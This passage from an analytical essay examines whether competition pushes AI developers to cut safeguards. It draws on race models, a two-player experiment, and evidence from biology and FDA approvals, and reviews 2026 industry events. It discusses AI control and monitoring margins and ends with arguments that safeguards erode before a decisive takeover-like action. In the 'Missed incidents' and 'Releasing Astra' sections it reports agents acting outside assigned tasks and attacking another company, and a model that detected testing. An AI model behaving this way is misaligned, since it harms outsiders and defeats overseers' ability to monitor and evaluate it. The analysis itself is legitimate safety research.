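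At a hostility of 0.5, the same leader can spend six months on safety, twice its lead, and still win. The follower could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 25%, and the follower values a 50% chance of the leader succeeding at least as much as winning that way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, suggests that companies might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because arriving first may not be a very big advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

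The model is probably too pessimistic in assuming that every step toward safety sets a company back by the same amount. If a company gets most of its protection from the safeguards that set it back least, a small lead allows more safety than the table suggests. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that a company, however reckless, can cause a disaster only if it wins.

### More rivals and more information

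Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than cutting precautions does. The average capability gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. When μ is 1 and hostility between teams is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Knowing more about rivals also tends to raise the risk. These are the chances of disaster with μ at 2 and maximum hostility:

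| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. If a follower knows the gap is small, it can work out how big a cut it needs to overtake the leader, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Races with a large gap don't offset this loss of safety, because a leader that is already completely safe can't become safer when the gap grows.

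There are exceptions. If μ and hostility are both low, the race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. If μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The finding about information also depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once. Real developers can watch each other for months and react, and some models that allow this give nearly the opposite result about secrecy.

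The finding about the number of teams has more support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Of the recent models, this one predicts shrinking safeguards most directly.

When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

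For example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 10 for every company, and otherwise one of three companies wins a prize worth 6. A company that races expects 0.7 × 6/3 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, while one that stays out while the others race expects −3. It is better off racing unless its own participation would raise the chance of catastrophe above about 42%. This may partly explain why some chief executives warn about AI, ask for regulation and build it anyway.

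### What a month of delay has to achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to speed up during the takeoff period. In the model, three identical developers each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Danger rises with capability, but safety research gradually reduces it, so a developer that moves more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chances of winning it.

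Gan measures danger as a hazard, which nearly equals the probability of catastrophe when it is small. A larger total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each developer has to judge how much hazard a month of delay would need to remove to be worthwhile.

At an interest rate of 3% a year, a one-month delay makes a developer's profits worth 0.25% less, even without rivals. With rivals, the delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize. When all three developers are level, each has a 33.3% chance, and falling a month behind lowers that to about 31.7%, a relative drop of about 5%. The prize makes up half of what a developer expects to earn, so this costs it another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

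In return, the developer makes only its own research safer, and that research accounts for a third of the total danger. So it will accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three developers would remove a hazard of at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Removing that much hazard would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

For N developers, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main case this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

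Under a common rule, all three developers delay together, so none falls behind and each benefits from all three delays. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it removes a hazard of at least 0.25%, about 1/33 of the threshold in the race.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
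| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with speed no help in winning the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Total compute doubles every six months in the model, so the common rule is not the complete halt it appears to be. After 69 months, total compute has grown nearly 2,900-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than a developer's entire compute at the start.

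Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, so the first row isn't a prediction. The model calculates how much more slowly the same developers would progress under other arrangements.

The contest for the prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, so the effect of removing the contest depends on which is removed first. If speed didn't help to win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. But if each developer first took account of all the danger it creates, instead of a third of it, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total improvement. The average of 91% and 39% is 65%, so the contest is the larger cause in this case, but 91% overstates its part.

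### One careful developer, or three

If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement from binding all three. A looser limit does about as well: a developer that alone limits capability research to 10% of its compute achieves 30% of the improvement from binding all three to that limit.

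The rivals slow down a little because each now has nearly a 50% chance of the prize and less left to gain. By Gan's formulas, another month's head start is worth about 2.25% of a rival's expected payoff instead of 2.5%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down if one company can credibly commit to caution. But Gan finds that near the starting point, rivals speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps anyway.

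Developers respond to more safety research by speeding up capability research, which offsets part of the benefit. When every developer's safety share rises from 5% of compute to 25%, each raises its capability research from 50% to 75%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers the chance to 4.1%. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if they kept their old pace, but it falls only to 66% because they don't. For larger improvements too, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

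AI control could have the same effect. Good monitoring makes each month of research less dangerous, so a developer has less reason to delay the next model. Moving to that model sooner could use up part of the control margin, even if the developer kept every safeguard.

Gan's model doesn't show developers cutting back on safety, however, because it fixes the share of compute they devote to it. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so a developer free to choose that share would lose nothing by moving compute from customers to safety, and would therefore do so. Real companies need the revenue, so they would move less. The main loss in Gan's race is time, because developers reach dangerous capabilities before safety researchers have had long enough to prepare for them.

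### How much depends on the inputs

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The most important ones come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which proposes American rules for slowing AI development and gives its numbers only "for the sake of example". In its example, with three leading companies, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, as estimated by outside experts, the chance would fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

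Gan uses the 40% figure to set how quickly safety research reduces danger, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would achieve the same reduction. The AI Futures Project didn't make that claim about a pause. The assumption matters because delay helps in the model only if people learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow it down.

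Many people would consider 75% far too high, so Gan repeats the calculation for 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hazard a month must remove for a racing developer to accept it | 8.3% | 1.7% |
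| The same hurdle compared with a common rule | 33 times as high | 6.9 times as high |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, averaged over both orders of removal | 65% | 44% |

If the risk from a takeoff at full speed is 25%, a common rule still removes most of the danger, but the race no longer causes most of it. Below about 12%, developers would spend more than half their compute on capability research even if speed didn't help them win anything. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates aren't specific to a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. But in this model, a chief executive who believed the risk was 5 to 10% would spend most of the company's compute on capability research even without pressure from rivals.

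If takeoff takes 12 months at the original pace instead of 18, and the contest is as strong as before, developers put 95% of their compute into capability research. A shorter takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so speeding up removes more exposure to it and developers have less reason to slow down.

The developers in Gan's model also start out even and keep the same research share throughout, so it can't show how a leader would react to a rival catching up.

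### When shared danger stops a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment. The companies can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

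The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is relative to how profitable it is. Suppose a company's profits grow by 20% a year when it develops at top speed and shrink by 10% a year when its rival does, and safety advances at half the companies' top speed.

If both companies race, each gains 20% − 10% = 10% for every year's worth of progress. Racing produces an extra half-year's worth of progress each year compared with pacing, so each company gains an extra 5% a year. If the yearly hazard from racing is below 5%, both companies prefer a race to permanent pacing, so pacing can't last.

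If the hazard is above 10%, a race in which neither company ever slows down can't last either. A leader that slows to the pace of safety gives up half of its 20% growth, or 10% a year, but avoids a danger that outweighs this loss even if its rival keeps racing. Between 5% and 10%, racing and slowing down are both stable outcomes, because each company will do what it expects the other to do.

In general, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α, where α is the growth from a company's own progress and β is the harm from its rival's. If safety advanced 90% as fast as the companies can, the limits in this example would fall to 1% and 2%. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint more stable in this model. In Gan's model it makes developers speed up, because they have no safe level to wait at and better safety only makes speed less dangerous.

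To make pacing work, the leader has to give up its lead by waiting while the follower races to catch up. Both then advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. The leader waits only if it doesn't start too far above the safe level. If safety knowledge is far behind, the leader would have to wait so long, and lose so much by waiting, that it races forever instead. In one of the paper's examples, slowing down against a rival that never slows down would reduce the leader's expected payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race.

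Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If companies reveal their models only on release, one of them can race in private until then. If the interval before release is four months, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos, and the safe pace is half of top speed, the racing company would be two months ahead before its rival noticed. In the range where both outcomes are possible, pacing lasts only if this interval is short enough. Above that range, pacing can last however long the interval is.

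*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats a different case, in which stopping is permanent and danger comes only from developing new AI. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. If both meant it, each wants to stop only if the other does, as the companies in this model do once danger is high.

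When each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the hazard equals the growth in profit from continuing alone. If another year of development alone would raise a company's profits by 20%, both may continue until the yearly hazard reaches 20%, which is very late to stop.

The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other to stop. If each thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire, because a company that can quickly see its rival stop has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

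*Racing to the precipice* reached a more pessimistic conclusion about information because a team in its model can use it only to decide how much safety to cut. Gan also finds that openness helps, at least in an extreme form. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are delayed and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

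*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shared danger does not restrain a race, because it threatens whoever comes first and whoever comes second, and so cancels out of the decision. On this view, the decision then depends on the fear of coming second to a rival with decisive power over everyone else. If coming second seems infinitely bad, dismantling safety measures becomes rational.

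The disagreement is partly about whether one developer can reduce the danger by slowing down. A leading developer can if the danger depends on the most advanced model and no rival is about to overtake the leader. A company only a few weeks ahead of several rivals can do much less, because one of them will soon build a similar model anyway.

### Dearer compute and help for one developer

Raising the price of compute to calm a race can reduce safety as well as speed. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, identical developers become safer when compute becomes more expensive only if θ > α/β. Here θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and α and β are how much safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute.

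Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and higher chip prices halve the compute developers use for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19%, because weaker systems are easier to make safe and this outweighs the loss of safety research. If θ is 0.5, the loss of research matters more, and the odds get 16% worse. Without a good estimate of θ, we can't use the model to tell whether expensive chips would help.

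Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar reversal. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of companies. According to UChicago News, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few companies, since each then has enough for both speed and safety.

A government could also help one developer pull ahead by subsidizing it. If the subsidy is so large that rivals can't compete, the developer can put its resources into safety until a disaster becomes very unlikely. But a moderate subsidy can increase the danger, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than the others. Jensen and colleagues explain that the developers without the subsidy may cut corners to keep up, and the more careful one may be unable to offset the added danger. They checked their claims by computer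 for many combinations of inputs rather than proving them.

This limits the usual argument for a large lead. A larger lead reduces the pressure on the leader but can make the follower more desperate. The follower's desperation matters a lot if its AI can also cause a catastrophe, but little if only the winner's can.

### When safeguards erode and when they hold

| | Safeguards tend to hold if | They tend to erode if | Main exception |
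|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | It is long compared with the time that safety costs | Rivals are close behind | A distant follower may cut corners and cause a catastrophe itself |
| Rivals | There are few | There are many | More rivals can reduce risk when each knows only its own capability |
| Shared danger | Developers believe it is high and that slowing down reduces it | They believe it is low, or that they can't affect it | Developers may race despite high danger if they don't trust each other |
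| Prize for arriving first | It is small, or latecomers can still win customers | It is large and permanent | Developers that see little danger race even without a prize |

Today's developers fit the models' conditions for safeguards to erode, both in the size of their leads and in the number of rivals. The leading American companies are usually a few months apart, and at least three are competing. In Gan's main case, going from two developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%.

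The size of the prize is harder to judge. In Gan's main case, a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% chance of winning it, so latecomers still do well. A leader would see a much larger prize if it expected its AI to improve itself until no rival could catch up, or if it expected a rival to use a decisive action against it.

The most hopeful condition in these models is that developers share the danger. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all voiced support for pacing after Amodei's September essay, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But it is easy for a chief executive to support a slowdown that hasn't begun, so these statements may not reflect what developers believe when they set their budgets, which is what matters in the models. The models also assume that developers calculate their best response correctly, which experiments with real people can test.

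None of the models distinguishes between types of safeguards, but in them the pressure to cut safeguards comes from lost time. Sampled monitoring uses so little of a lead that a developer has hardly any reason to drop it. The developer has much more reason to drop slow blocking checks and extensive human review.

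## Do people and companies in real races cut their safeguards?

The models assume that developers work out how much safety they can maintain while racing and then act on the answer. Real people might be more or less careful than that. In a recent experiment, volunteers competed in a simplified AI race, but only a few pounds were at stake. Studies of biologists and drug regulators cover serious work under time pressure, though not in AI. The AI companies' own record is the most relevant evidence, but it is hard to know what they would have done without competitors.

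### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

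The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe, or 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

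The average race should last nine rounds. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of that length, calculated from the rules, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
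| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race by half a step if the rival never does, so the temptation is strong even at the highest risk. But if both players choose Unsafe every time, they lose most of their expected earnings when the maximum risk is 60%, and nearly all of them when it is 90%. When it is 10%, they can expect to earn slightly more than if both had played safe, so participants who chose Unsafe at that level weren't being reckless.

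People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, though the researchers had predicted they would be. People who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often. Participants in the 10% group chose Unsafe more than the others, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other personal differences, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

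### What the game suggests about leaders

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a participant would do next. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that a participant who had just chosen Safe, and who had a 50% chance of switching to Unsafe if the rival had also chosen Safe, would have about a 65% chance of switching if the rival had chosen Unsafe.

Being ahead or behind had a smaller and less certain effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, a one-step lead lowered a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%, and being one step behind raised it to about 57%. This finding, which gives the paper its title, was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). The researchers had not planned to test for it when they designed the study.

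The effect also disappeared among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. For them, a one-step lead slightly raised the chance of choosing Unsafe again, from 50% to about 54%. Under the rules, a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so every leader had already chosen it at least once. The experiment therefore gives little support to the hope that a developer will become careful once it is ahead, at least if it took the lead by cutting safeguards.

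The rules may also explain why lagging players took more risks. Since only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and earn more in each round without expecting a setback. A real developer that is behind doesn't have this protection, because its AI could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the developer.

The researchers also simulated a population of players using simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 60% it was better to start with Unsafe and then copy, and at 10% to choose Unsafe every time. The first move matters a lot because copying can keep two players careful or careless, depending on how they started.

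If any of this carries over to AI, a careful leader should worry most about what its rivals appear to be doing. It may be able to keep its safeguards while they keep theirs, but find that much harder after one of them visibly cuts corners. But the experiment can't show that competition made people less safe, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing alone. A company also differs from the participants in having engineers, lawyers and a reputation, and in deciding over months rather than two minutes per round.

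### Protein structures finished in a hurry

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got, much as AI developers can't see each other's internal models. The archive also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers can measure how carefully a team worked separately from how important the protein was.

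Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a sample of 20,434 protein structures to test whether scientists did worse work on the most attractive projects. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many earlier papers discussed it. Then they compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

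Teams were racing each other for about 10% of the promising structures and 6% of the unpromising ones. They finished the promising ones more than two months sooner, saving a little over a tenth of the roughly 21 months that projects took on average from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The promising structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

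The results barely changed after allowing for proteins' size and complexity, which could make the promising ones harder to work out. A better test of whether difficulty explains the results comes from federally funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among these groups, but it should have been just as strong if difficulty were the cause.

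Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Those who believed the competition was intense reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. This is probably the most useful result for AI, because it concerns the checks themselves and not just the quality of the finished work.

When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lab, the promising ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, but the time saved fell to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the original difference in speed may therefore have come from faster labs choosing more promising proteins. The evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for the rushing that is supposed to have caused it.

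Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by depositing better structures of the same proteins, which usually meant repeating the whole experiment at about $120,000 each time. The study estimates that improving these structures has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Taking more care the first time would have been cheaper. An AI developer can also often repair rushed work later, but not if the mistake lets a dangerous model escape.

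### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Unlike the biologists, drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have no rival, but they do face deadlines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the agency in return for quick decisions. The agency has to complete nine out of ten reviews on time, within six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. If it misses too many deadlines, it may lose tens of millions of dollars that pay for its staff.

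In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on an American drug label.

The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. An agency official also noted that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then corrected the data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that the first version had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's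 records had missed many too.

The risk near a deadline was now three times the risk for other drugs, instead of nearly five times. These percentages come from only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors in the records can change the comparison substantially.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data and first showed that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen nearly twelvefold from its peak. There was no such peak in the sixth month before the deadlines existed, and when Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary drugs from 12 months to ten,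 the peak for those drugs moved with it.

They then looked at 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs received a warning, about 15% of those approved just before a deadline would. The study suggests that reviewers run short of time for the last stage of their work, when they settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

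In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenge this result too. They found clear errors in the data and argue that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and more of these factors included, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so at least one of the agency's own economists was arguing against its critics. The dispute is a good reason not to rely on the odds ratios, though it doesn't tell us who was right.

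*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) avoids part of the dispute by looking at informal deadlines around the world. Approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even where regulators have no formal quota. The December surges account for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in such surges had more serious side effects, including more hospitalizations and deaths.

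Difficult applications might take reviewers right up to a formal deadline, which would make drugs approved at the deadline riskier even if nobody had rushed. It is less obvious why difficult applications would be ready just before Christmas, so the Christmas pattern is better evidence that rushing itself does harm.

Safeguards can weaken without anyone removing them. The FDA's reviewers still completed every required step, so a list of completed reviews could not have shown whether they did worse work near a deadline. An AI developer that has promised to ship a model on a certain date could likewise run every test in its safety policy but leave too little time to think about the results.

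### Shorter tests and looser promises

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, though earlier testers had been given months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is plausible for known dangers, because a program can try thousands of dangerous requests overnight. It is less convincing for problems nobody has thought of yet, since people need time to notice something odd and work out what it means. We can't judge from the number of days alone whether the tests got worse.

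OpenAI also changed its safety framework that month. According to Rodriguez, the company may now relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get dangerous biological advice from a rival's model, refusing to give the same advice protects fewer people. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI control, because a rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents safer to run. A company that used the clause to cut back on monitoring its agents would be copying its rival's last move, as participants in the experiment did.

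In February 2026, Anthropic loosened a broader promise, made in 2023, to pause development or delay new models whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Time reported that the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the 2023 commitment and asked the company to honor it.

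This is the clearest evidence of race pressure in the companies' record, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Its promise became weaker while still sounding sensible. Asking the leader to slow down first is logical, since a company in third place would achieve little by stopping. But a lead of a few months is hard to measure, and a company that doesn't want to stop can usually find a benchmark on which it is behind.

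However, a company can loosen its promises without loosening its safeguards. After changing its policy, Anthropic published detailed reports on its monitoring and delayed its next pretraining run. The policy change removed a rule that might have forced the company to stop at a time it had not chosen.

### Releasing Astra

OpenAI faced a similar test in the summer of 2026. Sanders' letter also quotes the company's 2025 promise that if a model's capabilities reached a "critical" level, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. According to thezvi, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level, locked the model down and took some extra precautions. But Altman made clear that the company still meant to release Astra soon.

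OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, and it later released Astra even though its testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe. It is debatable whether this broke the promise. If "strong safeguards" means good security and monitoring, a company can have them without knowing what a model's goals are, and AI control exists for that situation. If the promise requires good evidence that the model is safe, OpenAI didn't have it.

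Either way, the testing was a weak safeguard. A safety test protects people only if some result would stop the release, and an inconclusive result evidently didn't stop this one. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI described Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", although Astra could often tell when it was being tested. A company under less pressure might also have released Astra, but waiting for better tests would have been easier.

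### Missed incidents

That same summer, OpenAI learned that its agents had been acting outside their assigned tasks for months. According to thezvi, it noticed only after they had attacked another company. Such failures can happen without anyone cutting a safeguard. Agents may have started new kinds of work that nobody had yet connected to the monitors, as seems to have happened with some of Anthropic's internal traffic.

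The share of the agents' work that people check shrinks as the agents do more, which can affect safety in much the same way as cutting a safeguard. This is probably an easier way for a busy company to lose its control margin than switching off a monitor that already works, because nobody has to propose or defend a cut.

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, describes a similar problem with the time between models. When people did most of the research, new models arrived slowly enough for researchers to study each one, design better tests and strengthen their defenses before the next. As AI speeds up the work, researchers have less time to do this. A developer could spend the same amount on safety every month and still know less about each model it uses.

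### Other explanations

Competition is only one possible reason for all this. Better tools can explain some of the shorter tests, but they can't explain the decision to release Astra after inconclusive tests, or why OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their promises.

Plain error explains the missed incidents better than a deliberate cut in monitoring, because a company that had made such a cut would have known about the gap, and OpenAI seems to have been surprised. Still, people make more mistakes when they are in a hurry, so error and competition can both be to blame. It would help to know whether anyone inside the company had asked for better monitoring and been told that it would take too long, but the public record doesn't settle this.

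The companies may also see less danger than their critics do. In Gan's model, a developer that believes the risk is low spends heavily on capability research even without rivals. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI saw little danger in Astra, because the company itself had put the model's abilities in its most serious category. Some of the people doing the work are worried. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, gives about a 40% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or worse, though he calls the number very approximate. An executive who sets the budget may have a much lower estimate.

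Another possibility is that a company neglects safeguards because other people bear much of the harm. Some industry leaders argue that the market already solves this, since customers will abandon a company whose agents misbehave. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express replies that OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders, not customers, so customers had little reason to punish the company. The writer considers legal liability the right remedy but notes that it applies only after the damage is done. A company without competitors would have the same weak incentive, although it could be more patient.

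Competition is most convincing as an explanation for the loosened promises, because both companies' new wording depends on what rivals do or where they stand. It probably also contributed to the release of Astra. It is least convincing for the missed incidents, which look more like the result of rapid growth and poor supervision. None of this is proof, because there is no leading developer without competitors to use as a comparison.

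### Delays and cuts at the same companies

The companies that loosened their promises also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused its largest training run, and Anthropic held back Mythos, postponed a pretraining run and adopted its 14-day wait. A simple race to the bottom would not produce this behavior. The experiment's participants also did not race as hard as they could. They chose Safe in more than a third of rounds, even though Unsafe always moved them faster and paid more in the round.

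Each company chose when to delay and for how long, and could change its mind, which helps to explain why the companies accepted the delays. Anthropic's six-week delay may have set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project. A developer that makes an open-ended promise to stop until its safeguards are good enough could lose its entire lead, and Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally. The pattern suggests that developers will accept small delays for safety if they control them, but are reluctant to accept a rule that might set them back much further.

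Public delays may still encourage other companies to be careful. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues, in a post quoted by thezvi, that the situation is so dangerous that a developer should stop capability research even if it has to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop. thezvi wasn't persuaded that things had reached that point, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. In the experiment, participants were less likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had chosen Safe, which gives a little support to Irving's claim that stopping would make it easier for others. But that game had only two players, and a developer that stops today has to hope that several others will follow.

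Stopping is also likely to set a developer back further as AI does more of the research. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If the company paused for a month today, its competitors would gain roughly a month on it. If a competitor's AI could do all of the research, that month might be worth several months of progress at today's speed, and the gap could keep widening. Companies made their voluntary delays of 2026 while people still did much of the research, so those delays may be weak evidence of what a leader would do once its AI could do all of it.

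## Are safeguards weakest when a decisive action is attempted?

No developer has yet attempted a decisive action, so the claim that safeguards will be weakest at that moment rests on argument. The delays and loosened promises of 2026 are only indirect evidence, because no company was then about to end the race or lose it for good.

The claim that safeguards are weakest when a decisive action is attempted can mean that the leader has fewer safeguards in force than it had a month earlier. It can also mean that the leader has kept them all but has a smaller control margin, because the action is more dangerous than the routine work those safeguards were good enough for. Some of the reasons people give for the claim support only the second meaning.

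### The argument for yes

A pessimist can give six reasons:

1. AI has become so fast that each hour of review holds up more work.
2. Earlier overhead has already used part of the lead.
3. The action needs wider permissions than routine work does.
4. Reviewers can't judge an unfamiliar plan quickly.
5. Secrecy shuts out outside auditors.
6. One undetected failure may be irreversible.

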